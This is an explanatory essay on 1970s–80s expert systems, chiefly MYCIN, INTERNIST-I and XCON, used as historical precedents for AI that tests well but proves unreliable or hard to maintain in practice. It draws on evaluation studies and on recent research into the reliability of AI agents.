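# Expert systems and IBM Watson Health as precedents for AI that is capable but not reliable

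## Capability, reliability and brittleness

An expert system is a program that applies if-then rules, collected from human specialists, to a narrow problem such as choosing an antibiotic or working out which parts a computer needs. Companies bought many of these programs in the 1980s and later abandoned most of them. IBM's question-answering system Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but the cancer products IBM then developed under the Watson name failed to become dependable medical tools. People now cite both episodes in arguments about the language models behind today's chatbots, as evidence that an AI system can be impressive long before it is reliable.

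The standard example of the puzzle is MYCIN, which Stanford University researchers developed in the 1970s to advise physicians on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, reported that MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians. It matched specialists in bacterial diseases, at least when they did the task in the same way as the program. Yet it had never gone into routine use. McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, asked people in the field whether it would be all right to sell copies to doctors. Some said yes, if it could be kept up to date with new drugs and newly discovered bacteria. Others thought it was far from usable outside experiments because it did not indicate the limits of its knowledge. MYCIN was not unusual among early systems, as four of the six that *A Natural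 History of Expert Systems* (1989) names never got past the prototype stage.

Capability is what a system can do at its best or on average, and it is usually measured by a test score. Reliability is how far people can count on a system: it gives the same result each time, copes with changed conditions, signals when it may be wrong, and keeps its errors small. The four parts of this definition come from engineering. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked at how industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car-making judge their systems and found these four concerns recurring. They call them consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and argue that none of them follows from capability. A very capable system can be unreliable, and a modest one can be highly reliable within its limits. In *New Paper* (2026), a summary for general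 readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that accuracy is about how often a system fails, while reliability is about how it fails.

Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance, often without warning, on cases slightly outside those that a system's builders had in mind. McCarthy called expert systems brittle, meaning that they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually did not detect their own limitations. Brittleness is only one kind of unreliability, since a system may also make scattered errors on ordinary cases.

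### Two programs with the same score

Two programs that recommend drug doses at a clinic could each be right in 90 of 100 cases but make different kinds of errors. One might be right for every adult and wrong for all ten children, while the other makes its ten errors at random, so that nothing about the patient helps predict them. Both would get the same score on a test of accuracy.

The clinic can work around the program that fails on children by having a doctor dose them. This takes the doctor's time for ten of the 100 cases and, if the doctor makes no mistakes, leaves no errors. No similar rule works for the program that makes its ten errors at random. A doctor who checks ten of its cases will catch one error on average and miss the other nine. Checking fifty catches about five. To be sure of catching them all, the doctor has to check all 100, and then the program saves very little work.

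If errors occur independently from run to run, the clinic can raise accuracy from 90 percent to about 97 percent by running the program three times and taking the majority answer. This does not correct an error that recurs every time for the same patient, and it is hard to apply to a program that takes actions, because the first run may already have sent a payment. A warning signal would work better. If the program marked ten cases as doubtful, and those were the ten it got wrong, the clinic would be as well off as with the program that fails on children. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) uses a mathematical model to reach a similar conclusion, that an AI that "knows what it doesn't know" can outperform an accurate but overconfident one.

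The difference also shrinks as accuracy rises, and it disappears at 100 percent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but they estimate that for unsupervised, high-stakes work the pattern of errors stops mattering only when accuracy reaches somewhere between 99.9 and 99.999 percent.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested whether real users find the patterns in an AI's failures. In a game, online workers judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, and an AI called Marvin recommended an answer. Accepting the recommendation earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 cents if Marvin was wrong, while declining it earned nothing. If Marvin was right on 90 objects in 100, a worker would make $2.00 by accepting every recommendation and $3.60 by declining only the wrong ones. If the failures are random, a worker can expect to make at most $2.00.

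Workers did learn, and they earned more when Marvin's errors could be described simply. One worker, whose Marvin failed on small circles, first learned to distrust it on small red circles, then wrongly trusted it on small blue ones, and settled on the right rule after about 45 rounds. Learning was somewhat easier in the game than in real life, because workers heard at once whether each decision was right, which a doctor may not learn for weeks. Bansal and colleagues also dropped the worst-performing quarter of the workers, to remove people who were not trying.

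*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a user study in which people played a combat game alongside an AI rigged to stop fighting in specific situations, for instance when an enemy stood in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who worked out the trigger switched the AI off at the right moments, and they could also prevent the failure by luring the enemy out of that corner. The paper suggests that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may therefore make the better teammate.

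In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool that drew ten diagrams and got one, three or five of them wrong. The errors were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. It made no significant difference whether the errors were on easy or complex diagrams, although the researchers had expected errors on easy ones to put people off more.

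Both error patterns were probably about equally easy to spot, so this does not contradict the assembly-line result. It does suggest that people can tolerate a tool whose failures are unlike a person's, such as a calculator, the example Anthis and colleagues give. The bids are less reassuring, because people offered only 6 cents less for the tool when its demonstrated success rate dropped from 90 percent to 50 percent. They had to write their own instructions for the tool, so the rate they had watched was not exactly their own chance of success, but this still looks like a weak response to a large change.

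### How an expert system is made

Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, divide an expert system into two main parts: a knowledge base, which stores rules and facts about the subject, and an inference engine, the program that applies them to a particular case.

An expert system's rules come from interviews in which a "knowledge engineer" watches a specialist solve real cases and writes down what they do. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986), which draws on projects at Xerox and elsewhere, explains that the engineer then works through a test case by following the written rules, and the specialist points out whatever is missing or wrong. At first, every case reveals an important gap or error. Textbooks help less than one might expect, because much of what experts use seems too obvious to them to publish. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the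 Thresholds of Knowledge*, estimated that competent work on many practical tasks needed only 50 to 1,000 rules.

Suppose a garage wants a program that tells drivers what to do when a car will not start. The mechanic explains, and the knowledge engineer writes two rules:

- Rule 1: IF the engine does not turn over AND the headlights are dim, THEN the battery is flat.
- Rule 2: IF the battery is flat, THEN connect it to a charger.

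MYCIN mostly worked backwards from a goal, and the garage program can do the same, starting with the goal of finding a remedy. Rule 2 provides one if the battery is flat. Under Rule 1, the battery is flat if two conditions are true, one about the engine and one about the headlights, so the program asks the driver about both. If the driver answers yes to each question, the program recommends the charger, which is good advice for many cars.

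Then a driver in the mountains uses the program after a night at minus 25 degrees. The engine does not turn over, the headlights are dim, and the battery is flat. It has also frozen, as flat batteries easily do, and a frozen battery can explode on a charger. The program still recommends the charger. The mechanic works in a mild town and never thought to mention ice, so no rule covers it and the program does not check for it. Adding a third rule about frozen batteries would not be enough, because Rule 2 would still apply. Someone has to change Rule 2 itself, and in a knowledge base of a thousand rules, someone has to find every rule the new fact affects.

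MYCIN could fail in the same way. When a user entered cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy remarked that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before. When a user entered bacteria that MYCIN did not recognize, it printed "unrecognized response". This was cruder but much safer, because users can plan around a program that stops more easily than around a plausible answer that omits the urgent part of the treatment.

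Lenat and Feigenbaum described expert systems as operating on a high plateau of competence and then dropping off the edge. They said people have an edge too, but their plateau is broader and the drop is gentler. An engineer facing an unfamiliar circuit still knows some general electronics and can try switching it off and on. They suggested that a program for diagnosing skin diseases, with nothing similar to fall back on, might diagnose measles in an old car with reddish spots.

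In principle, an expert system is therefore more like the clinic's program that fails on children than the one that fails at random, because its failures cluster outside its subject. McCarthy thought that MYCIN did reasonably well for a user who had common sense and understood its limitations. But those limitations are hard to identify. The rules often do not state where they stop applying, as Bobrow and colleagues observed, and the specialist who supplied them may never have had reason to think about it.

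### Language-model agents

A language model acquires its abilities by learning to predict text from an enormous collection, and its developers then adjust it with feedback on its answers, so it has no list of rules for a specialist to read through and correct. A language-model agent is a language model with tools and a goal. It might search the web, run code or change a database, then look at the result and choose its next action, continuing on its own for many steps. It has also learned a good deal about cars, measles and frozen batteries, so it would mostly avoid the failures described above. But its results can vary between runs of the same task, as Rabanser and colleagues point out. Its abilities also form what researchers call a jagged frontier rather than a plateau, meaning that it fails at some things people find easy and succeeds at others they find hard. Because an agent acts, its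 mistakes can do direct damage. Most are harmless and a few are catastrophic, according to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026).

### What makes an old failure evidence

People who expect AI to change the world slowly, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), can cite expert systems and Watson as cases where dependable use was far harder to achieve than a good demonstration. Anyone who fears that AI could escape human control within a few years needs to explain why the same difficulty will not slow AI down. Some critics of the slow view, such as oliviahelens in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, object to drawing conclusions about AI from past technologies.

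A precedent has to share a cause with the present case. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, were trying to build a program that could reason by analogy. They wrote that most analogies work because some common cause made the two things alike, and that the same cause has often produced further likenesses that nobody has noticed yet. Lenat and Feigenbaum later added that where the causes have nothing in common, the resemblance is more likely a coincidence, useful as a literary device.

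MYCIN did well in tests and stayed out of use, but this proves little about today's agents, which also do well in tests. MYCIN gave flawed advice about cholera because it had no concept of death. A language model is trained on plenty of text about people dying of cholera, so that cause has gone. Another part of MYCIN's trouble may have been that tests in the program's own format are weak evidence of how it would perform on a ward, and that could easily still be true of today's agents.

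The failure must also have been one of reliability, since products are abandoned for other reasons too. Bobrow and colleagues describe Darn, a Xerox prototype meant to help technicians diagnose faults in a troublesome computer disk. The project paused for three months, and by the time it resumed, the disk had been superseded by one with a single, easily replaced circuit board, so Darn was no longer needed. Darn would belong in any count of abandoned expert systems, but its abandonment is no evidence about whether technicians could have trusted its diagnoses.

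## MYCIN and INTERNIST-I, medical programs that tested well and stayed out of the clinic

A doctor who suspects meningitis has to choose antibiotics before the laboratory has identified the organism, because waiting can kill the patient. MYCIN was meant to help with that choice by working out which of 120 organisms might be causing the infection, then finding a drug or combination of drugs that would work against the likely ones and be safe for the patient.

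### Rules and certainty factors

Like the garage program described earlier, MYCIN reasoned backward from a goal. To recommend a drug it needed the identity of the organism, so it went through the rules that could establish one and asked the doctor for the facts they required. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, gives several of the rules in English. Slightly reworded, one of them is:

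- IF the organism is gram-negative (it turns pink in a standard staining test) AND it is rod-shaped AND it grows in the presence of oxygen, THEN there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number between -1 and +1 that expresses how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion. At +1 the conclusion is certain, at -1 it is ruled out, and at 0 there is either no evidence or equal evidence for and against it. The facts used in a rule also have certainty factors. Suppose the stain is certain (1.0), the rod shape is likely (0.8) and growth in oxygen is less so (0.6). MYCIN would take the lowest of the three, 0.6, and multiply it by the rule's own 0.8, giving the conclusion a certainty factor of 0.48.

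If a second rule supported the same family with a certainty factor of 0.4, MYCIN combined it with the earlier 0.48 using the formula X + Y(1 - X), which gives 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.52, or about 0.69. Each new piece of supporting evidence closed part of the remaining gap to certainty. MYCIN treated any conclusion with a certainty factor of 0.2 or below as unknown.

The builders chose this scheme because ordinary probabilities would have required many more numbers than their experts could supply. They described its faults in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of their book on the project. Weak evidence added up too fast, so ten rules at 0.2 each brought a conclusion to 0.89. Fever and a high white cell count are partly the same evidence, but the program could count both in full. The numbers also mixed likelihood with danger. The rule for burned patients gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*,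 a bacterium that often kills and resists most common antibiotics. MYCIN therefore lacked calibration, a match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right, so a certainty factor of 0.8 did not mean that it would be right 80 percent of the time.

In 1979 Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper, who worked on the project, tested how much the exact values of MYCIN's certainty factors mattered. They rounded them to coarser and coarser scales and reran ten meningitis cases. When the only values left were 0, 0.5 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine of the ten cases, but the recommended treatment changed in only three. The builders explained that a single drug often covers many organisms. MYCIN's task was forgiving in this respect, because a less precise diagnosis could still lead to the same prescription.

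### The blinded test

The builders formally evaluated MYCIN's advice three times. In the first two rounds, which they describe in *The Problem of Evaluation*, specialists reviewed its advice on blood infections and approved of it in about 75 percent of cases. This disappointed the builders, who had wanted 90 percent before they let doctors use the program. But they did not know how often specialists would approve of one another's advice. The specialists also knew they were judging a computer, and one objected that it had no adequate sense of how sick the patient was.

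Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, therefore concealed MYCIN's prescriptions among prescriptions written by people. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten patients with meningitis from the records of a county hospital. The cases had to be difficult and varied, with at least one each of viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous meningitis and no more than three viral cases. The team ran MYCIN on a detailed written summary of each case. Five Stanford faculty specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed from the same summaries, with no time limit and any reference books they wanted. The treatment the hospital had actually given was the tenth prescription for each case.

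Eight specialists from other institutions then received the ten prescriptions for each case, in random order and a uniform format. They did not know that one came from a computer. Each evaluator first wrote their own prescription, then rated each of the ten as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. With ten cases and eight evaluators, each prescriber received 80 ratings.

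The evaluators found MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable in 52 of 80 ratings (65 percent). The five faculty specialists each received between 34 and 50 acceptable ratings (42.5 to 62.5 percent). The hospital's actual treatment received 46, the resident 36 and the student 24.

Yu and colleagues also checked whether each treatment would have worked against the microbe that the hospital eventually identified, a test that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the prescription. MYCIN's prescriptions covered every treatable microbe. Human prescribers failed to cover one seven times, including five times in a case of tuberculous meningitis. Three of the faculty specialists had no failures, and neither did the hospital's own doctors, but those doctors had prescribed much more heavily. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN's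 restraint probably lost it some approval. In the three cases where it did not get approval from a majority of the evaluators, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and at least half of the evaluators wanted two drugs.

These results support the claim that MYCIN was about as good as Stanford's specialists at this task, but its lead of two ratings in 80 over the best of them is too small to show that it was better. Reed Letsinger, a graduate student who reanalysed the data, found that two evaluators would disagree about whether a treatment was acceptable roughly four times in ten. He also scored the evaluators' own prescriptions using their colleagues' ratings, and half of the evaluators scored higher than any of the ten original prescribers, including MYCIN.

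Ten cases are also too few to show that a program rarely makes a dangerous mistake. A program that missed a treatable infection in 10 percent of cases would still have about a 35 percent chance of getting through ten cases without a miss (0.9 to the tenth power). Yu and colleagues named the small number of cases as their main limitation. They added that several hundred other cases had confirmed the program's competence, but gave no figures for them.

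Testing MYCIN on more cases of the same kind would still have left other gaps. On a ward, somebody has to notice a faint rash, decide that a week of headaches is worth recording, and type it all in correctly. In the study, people had done most of this before MYCIN started. In one case, a week of headaches was a subtle clue to tuberculous meningitis, and MYCIN could use it because the summary included it. MYCIN could tolerate some missing information, though. One patient had a purple rash that pointed to a particular bacterium, and Yu and colleagues explained that MYCIN would have treated for that bacterium even if a doctor had overlooked the rash, because of the patient's age and spinal fluid results. But all ten patients had infectious meningitis, so the test could not show what MYCIN would do with a patient whose illness its rules didn't cover.

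Yu and colleagues wrote that the data "demonstrate the program's reliability", but it would be more accurate to say that the data demonstrated its capability on well-described cases within its subject. MYCIN's builders later listed nine steps in developing an expert system, from first design to general release. The fourth was a structured test of performance, and the fifth, which MYCIN never reached, was to find out whether the intended users would accept the program.

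### Why no ward tried it

According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the book by MYCIN's builders, the program was fully operational and they could have tested it clinically with little extra work. They decided not to because they expected doctors to reject it for "mundane reasons" unrelated to the quality of its advice. A common explanation is instead that hospitals were afraid of being sued. *The Doctor Program That Outperformed Doctors*, a short online history, attributes MYCIN's absence from clinics to concerns over liability and trust.

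To use MYCIN, a doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to 50 or 60 questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results already stored on other computers at Stanford. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. Most doctors were also satisfied with how they chose antibiotics, even though MYCIN's builders had evidence that doctors often chose badly.

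Some of this went back to an early design decision. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes the builders' first idea, a program that would monitor doctors' prescriptions and warn about inappropriate ones, using data from the pharmacy, the clinical laboratory and the bacteriology laboratory. A program that asked the doctor questions appealed to them partly because the three computers would have been hard to connect. This made the research easier, but doctors had to enter the data themselves.

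The project was also running out of people and money. Two of its infectious-disease physicians were leaving Stanford. After three years of support from the US National Institutes of Health, the builders could find funding only for the AI side of the work. They admit they had also lost enthusiasm for a clinical trial, because they had found flaws in MYCIN's design and preferred to address them in a new system. In *Major Lessons from This Work* they add that suitable computers were too expensive, and that MYCIN covered too little of medicine to be worth the cost.

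MYCIN's developers retired its infectious-disease knowledge base in 1978. Within five years a new generation of antibiotics had changed the treatment of several common infections, and MYCIN's rules were out of date. A hospital that had installed the program in 1978 and never updated it would have received steadily worse advice.

MYCIN's builders discuss liability in their book as one consideration among several. They point out that a doctor who follows a program's advice without understanding the alternatives may be legally negligent, and they also mention professional pride. Yu and colleagues listed the legal implications among the questions still to be answered. Neither source supports the claim that liability was the only or main reason MYCIN stayed out of use.

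The builders' explanation also has a weakness, because it rests on a prediction. Nobody offered MYCIN to doctors on a ward, so none ever turned it down. The best evidence for the prediction is the builders' next program, ONCOCIN, which advised on chemotherapy and went into limited use at Stanford's cancer clinic in May 1981. Doctors entered data on a screen that looked like the paper form they would otherwise have filled in. This took five to seven minutes, and they needed only half an hour of training. ONCOCIN suggests that doctors would use an expert system if it fitted into their day.

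If the builders are right, MYCIN's absence from the wards is weak evidence that it was unreliable, because doctors may well avoid even a reliable program if it takes an hour to use. Better evidence comes from people who deliberately gave it odd cases.

### What the doctor had to supply

The best known of these cases is McCarthy's cholera patient, for whom MYCIN prescribed an antibiotic but not the fluids the patient urgently needed. McCarthy connected such failures with the program's ontology, the set of things it could hold information about. The ontology included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death. MYCIN also could not compare one patient with another, which would have made it difficult to modify it to learn from its cases.

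McCarthy still thought MYCIN adequate for a user with common sense, since a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea and would look elsewhere for how to do it. He suspected that some people who called MYCIN unusable were influenced by programmers' habit of assuming that their users are idiots. But he left open the possibility that even a program for such a narrow subject needs some common sense of its own.

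His defence works for cholera, because any doctor knows that severe diarrhoea is dangerous, but it works less well for omissions that only a specialist would notice. Yu and colleagues thought MYCIN could be most valuable to practising physicians with limited experience of particular infections, and these are the doctors least likely to notice when a plausible recommendation leaves something out.

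McCarthy also told MYCIN that a sample of amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb, had come from a male patient, and the program accepted it. The builders call this malicious and say they knew of no safeguard against malice or ignorance. A doctor would not enter this on purpose, but someone could easily record the wrong sex for a patient, and a colleague who heard both facts would ask which one was wrong.

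### INTERNIST-I and the whole of internal medicine

MYCIN's builders had limited the risk of unusual cases by choosing a narrow subject. At the University of Pittsburgh, the computer scientist Harry Pople and the physician Jack Myers instead built INTERNIST-I to diagnose diseases across all of internal medicine. By 1982, after 15 person-years of work, it contained profiles of over 500 diseases and about 3,550 possible findings, such as symptoms and test results.

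Each profile lists the findings that can occur in a disease and gives each finding two numbers, one for how strongly it suggests the disease and one for how often patients with the disease have it. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, jaundice has a 1 for the first, because it usually has some other cause, and a 3 for the second, because about half of these patients have it. The program added 4 points to the score for alcoholic hepatitis if a patient had jaundice and subtracted 7 if the patient was known not to have jaundice. It also subtracted points for any finding the disease could not explain. It settled on a diagnosis once the leading disease was at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor or had no competitor left.

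In *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) tested the program on 19 difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. They compared its diagnoses with those of the hospital's clinicians and the case discussants, experts who had reasoned through each case for the journal. INTERNIST-I received only the findings that the discussant had seen. The results for the 43 major diagnoses in these cases were as follows:

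| | INTERNIST-I | Hospital clinicians | Case discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, stated as definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, given as the leading possibility | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses given | 11 | 13 | 13 |

INTERNIST-I found 25 of the 43 diagnoses, compared with 28 for the clinicians and 35 for the discussants. This is impressive for a program that added up points, on cases the journal had printed because they were hard. It was also fairly cautious, making only five definite wrong diagnoses, compared with eight for the clinicians and eleven for the discussants. In four of the program's five instances, the discussants were wrong too.

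But the researchers had started with 42 cases and dropped 23 because the knowledge base lacked at least one major diagnosis in each. They reported this openly and considered it fair, since the program cannot name a disease it does not contain. They estimated that the knowledge base covered 70 to 75 percent of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If a difficult patient has three major diagnoses, the chance that all three are covered is at most 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42 percent. The published score applies only to patients whose major diagnoses are all in the knowledge base. The researchers could select those patients by looking up the final diagnoses, but a doctor consults the program while the diagnosis is still unknown, and so cannot tell whether the score applies.

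Miller and colleagues concluded that INTERNIST-I was not reliable enough for clinical use, and said they had never intended the study to validate it for that purpose. They traced its most frequent error, which occurred six times, to the way it explained findings. Once it had settled on a disease, it attributed every finding in that disease's profile to the disease, ignored those findings from then on, and could not reverse the decision if contradictory evidence appeared. In one case it attributed a patient's low potassium to brain dysfunction caused by liver disease. Low potassium can help bring on that condition, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium.

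Other errors occurred because the profiles could not express some kinds of knowledge. INTERNIST-I could not reason about anatomy. In one patient with pancreatitis, it failed to distinguish a stomach compressed by the pancreas from one compressed by the liver, and it diagnosed liver cancer. It had no representation of time, so it put all the findings into a single list regardless of the order they appeared in. It often could not tell how severe a problem was. Like MYCIN, it counted related findings twice, for example when the same pigment was raised in the blood and present in the urine.

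Unlike the cholera example, these failures happened well within the program's subject, on cases the researchers had already screened for it, so a doctor could not have avoided them by learning which diseases the program covered. INTERNIST-I is therefore a better precedent than MYCIN for a system that is capable but not reliable, and its developers judged it that way themselves. They proposed to reorganize the knowledge base around causes for a successor called CADUCEUS. After that, they wrote, a trial with new patients would have to compare the program with clinicians on accuracy, cost and danger to the patient.

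Pople (1982), in *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems*, gave a more general reason why doctors had been slow to adopt diagnostic programs. Most of these programs assumed a well-structured problem, and he argued that diagnosis is not one. If he was right, a faster computer and a better keyboard would not have been enough to get such programs into clinics. ONCOCIN does not show whether Pople or MYCIN's builders were right, because it was much more convenient than MYCIN but also had a much better structured task. Written treatment plans already contained most of the knowledge it needed.

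## XCON, which became dependable through constant maintenance

XCON, also called R1, was an expert system with a well-structured task, and it went into daily use at the Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer manufacturer. It checked customers' orders for VAX computers, added any missing parts and worked out how everything should fit together.

Digital let customers choose from a long list of parts, so most of the machines it sold were one of a kind. Employees called technical editors checked each order for missing or incompatible parts and told the technicians how to assemble the machine. A typical order had about 90 components, including cabinets and cables. Digital had already tried and failed three times to automate this work. Bobrow and colleagues attributed the failures at least partly to conventional programming, which made it hard to see how the pieces of a program affected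 one another, or to change them as people learned more about the task.

John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie-Mellon University, took on the problem in December 1978. In his technical report *R1* (McDermott, 1980), he counted 420 parts available for the VAX. Each had about eight relevant properties, such as voltage, for a total of more than 3,300 facts. The rules for combining the parts were harder to collect, because much of this knowledge existed only in the heads of Digital's experts.

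The rules could be fiddly. Circuit boards plug into frames called backplanes, which have either four or nine slots. A box has room for five four-slot backplanes, and a nine-slot backplane can usually replace two of them. But it cannot replace the second and third, because those two draw power from different regulators, and all the boards in a backplane must use the same one.

### How a rule fires

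XCON worked forward from the order, whereas MYCIN mostly worked backward from a goal. It kept a description of the order and of the partly finished layout in a working memory. On each cycle, it found every rule whose conditions matched the contents of that memory, chose one and carried out its action. This changed the memory, so different rules applied on the next cycle. One rule, slightly shortened, is:

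- IF the current task is assigning devices to controllers AND there is an unassigned disk drive with two ports AND two controllers of the type it needs have no devices yet, THEN assign the drive to both controllers.

When several rules applied at once, their order often made no difference. But if one rule covered a special case of another, XCON chose the more specific one. McDermott could therefore often add an exception as a new rule and leave the general rule alone. The garage program's frozen battery would have been easier to handle in such a system, because a rule about frozen flat batteries could fire before the general rule about flat batteries, though someone would still have had to anticipate that a battery could be frozen.

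XCON could place 90 components one after another and rarely have to undo a choice, even though it had many possible sequences of steps to choose from. McDermott calculated in *R1*, the short conference version of the report, that on average three different rules could follow any given rule. An order took about 800 steps, and even ten steps with three options each allow 59,049 different sequences. XCON did not have to search through them, because at almost every step it had enough information to pick a move that it would never need to undo. The main exception was the sequence of certain circuit boards, where it sometimes had to reject an arrangement and try another, though it rarely rejected more than two.

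INTERNIST-I made its most frequent error because it could not reverse its choice of a disease. XCON did not need to reverse its choices because a computer's parts can be added one at a time, in a suitable order, without removing any later. McDermott had expected to write rules for detecting and undoing wrong choices, but found them unnecessary.

### From a good test to daily use

*The Formative Years*, McDermott's 1981 history of the project, describes a first prototype with about 250 rules that could configure simple orders. Digital wanted a version by the end of September 1979 that would get at least 75 percent of orders right. McDermott showed XCON's layouts to experts, who pointed out mistakes, and he often wrote several new rules after each conversation. By the deadline, XCON had about 750 rules. Handling special situations had turned out to require twice as much knowledge as the basic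 task.

Digital then gave XCON 50 recent orders and had six experts check the results. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, so at least 38 of the 50 layouts were right the first time. Ten of the mistakes concerned details that the human editors did not normally work out. The experts were extremely impressed and thought XCON would probably do better than people, whose attention lapses. Developing XCON to this point had taken less than one person-year.

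XCON went into regular use in January 1980. A technical editor became its "supervisor" and checked its diagrams before passing them to the technicians. Between May and December, the supervisors at Digital's plants filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. This disturbed many people at the company, who had expected XCON to get at least 90 percent of orders right soon after the test.

The reports were spread fairly evenly over five causes:

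- an incorrect description of a part in the database
- incorrect knowledge about how to configure the parts
- missing knowledge about how to configure them
- an error in the data that people had entered
- confusion on the part of the person who filed the report.

If the split had been even, the first three causes would have affected 24 percent of orders, which is close to the 12 mistakes in 50 orders that the experts had found. The comparison is rough, partly because McDermott and three colleagues had rewritten XCON in the meantime and orders had become more complex. But it suggests that the test gave a fair idea of how often XCON went wrong, and that people at Digital overestimated how much fixing those 12 mistakes would help. McDermott's explanation was that XCON had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders, so its knowledge was still very incomplete.

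Each report went first to an engineer named Vaidis Mongirdas, who decided whether the layout was wrong and why. Database errors then went to the people who collected information about parts, faulty or missing rules went to the programmers, and bad input and mistaken reports went to a third group. Bobrow and colleagues say that a specific person was responsible for each of the first four causes. The remedy might be to redesign a set of rules, rewrite the instructions, or change how people entered orders.

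In July 1980 a manager at one plant complained that XCON was less helpful than it might be because it added missing parts to incomplete orders. This shocked McDermott, because adding missing parts was one of the main reasons for building XCON. About 20 percent of orders were incomplete, and the plant assembled what it could while someone asked the customer about the rest. Workers couldn't use a layout that included parts nobody had ordered. The team changed XCON to configure incomplete orders twice, the second time leaving out whatever depended on a missing part. The experts who checked the 50 test orders could hardly have caught this problem, since they were judging whether the layouts were correct.

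### Fifty person-years of work

Digital set up a group of 12 to look after XCON: a manager, three people to collect data, five to maintain and extend the program, and three to work out how the rest of the company should use it. Polit, a Digital employee, recalls in *R1 And Beyond* that most of the group were engineers with no expertise in AI, and that none of them knew the language in which McDermott had written the rules. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie-Mellon before they could take over maintenance. Digital later started a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship to avoid repeating this with other systems. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and that a system nobody updated would quickly become obsolete, as MYCIN's knowledge base did.

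According to Bobrow and colleagues, XCON grew from about 750 rules in early 1980 to about 3,500 by 1986, and this took more than 50 person-years. They give a breakdown for 2,500 of the added rules:

| Purpose of the added rules | Share |
|---|---|
| Major refinements to XCON's knowledge | Just under 40% |
| Minor refinements to improve its output | 10% |
| Configuring new types of computer | About 35% |
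| New tasks, such as laying out cables and racks | About 15% |

About half of these rules improved how XCON did its existing job, and the other half gave it more to do. If the effort was split the same way, Digital and Carnegie-Mellon spent about 25 person-years improving a program that had impressed the experts after less than one. Rules are a crude measure of effort, but even if this estimate is five times too high, most of the work would still have come after the successful test.

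All these additions made the knowledge base harder to understand. The rewrite in 1980 took four person-months and reduced about 750 rules to 500, even though it added some capabilities. Many of the old rules had been redundant, or had handled individual cases that a single general rule could cover. McDermott expected XCON to need rewriting again, and he was right. By 1987 it had 6,200 rules, and Digital was changing about half of them every year. It still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change, so the company was writing a successor in a new rule language designed for easier maintenance.

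### What "97 percent" measures

By 1986 XCON configured over 97 percent of the orders that Digital received for VAX-11 systems, though the share it configured correctly could have been lower. In 1980, when the plants were already using XCON regularly, they still reported problems with 40 percent of orders. Bobrow and colleagues write that XCON had made configurations more accurate, but they do not say by how much. They also say that its layouts were much more consistent in style than those of the technical editors, which let Digital adjust the factory to more standard orders.

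The better evidence that XCON became dependable is that Digital kept using it. Polit reports that it configured the orders for all VAX-11 computers made in the United States and had become an integral part of manufacturing. Polit worked for Digital and had reason to be proud of XCON, but Digital also had a strong financial reason to notice bad layouts. Customers paid only once their machines were working, so a missing part delayed payment as well as delivery. Bobrow and colleagues judged that maintenance was still expensive in 1986 but well worth the cost.

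### Why it worked at Digital

Digital nearly cancelled XCON three times before it became dependable. Bobrow and colleagues attribute this to the name "expert system", which led people to expect an expert from the start, when the prototype kept making mistakes. McDermott thought the project survived partly because the people closest to it believed in it and were willing to overlook its mistakes, while its spokesmen worked hard to keep everyone else's expectations low.

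The nature of its task also helped make XCON dependable. It worked from a closed catalogue of parts. The catalogue kept changing, but Digital decided what was in it and could describe each new part to the program. INTERNIST-I's developers had no such control over which diseases a patient might have. Even a closed catalogue can be too large for a new system, though. McDermott and Digital almost started with the PDP-11, an older family of computers with more than ten times as many parts and more ambiguous rules for combining them. McDermott thought that if they had, Digital would probably never have adopted XCON. Digital extended XCON to the PDP-11 later, when the company had a trained group to do the work.

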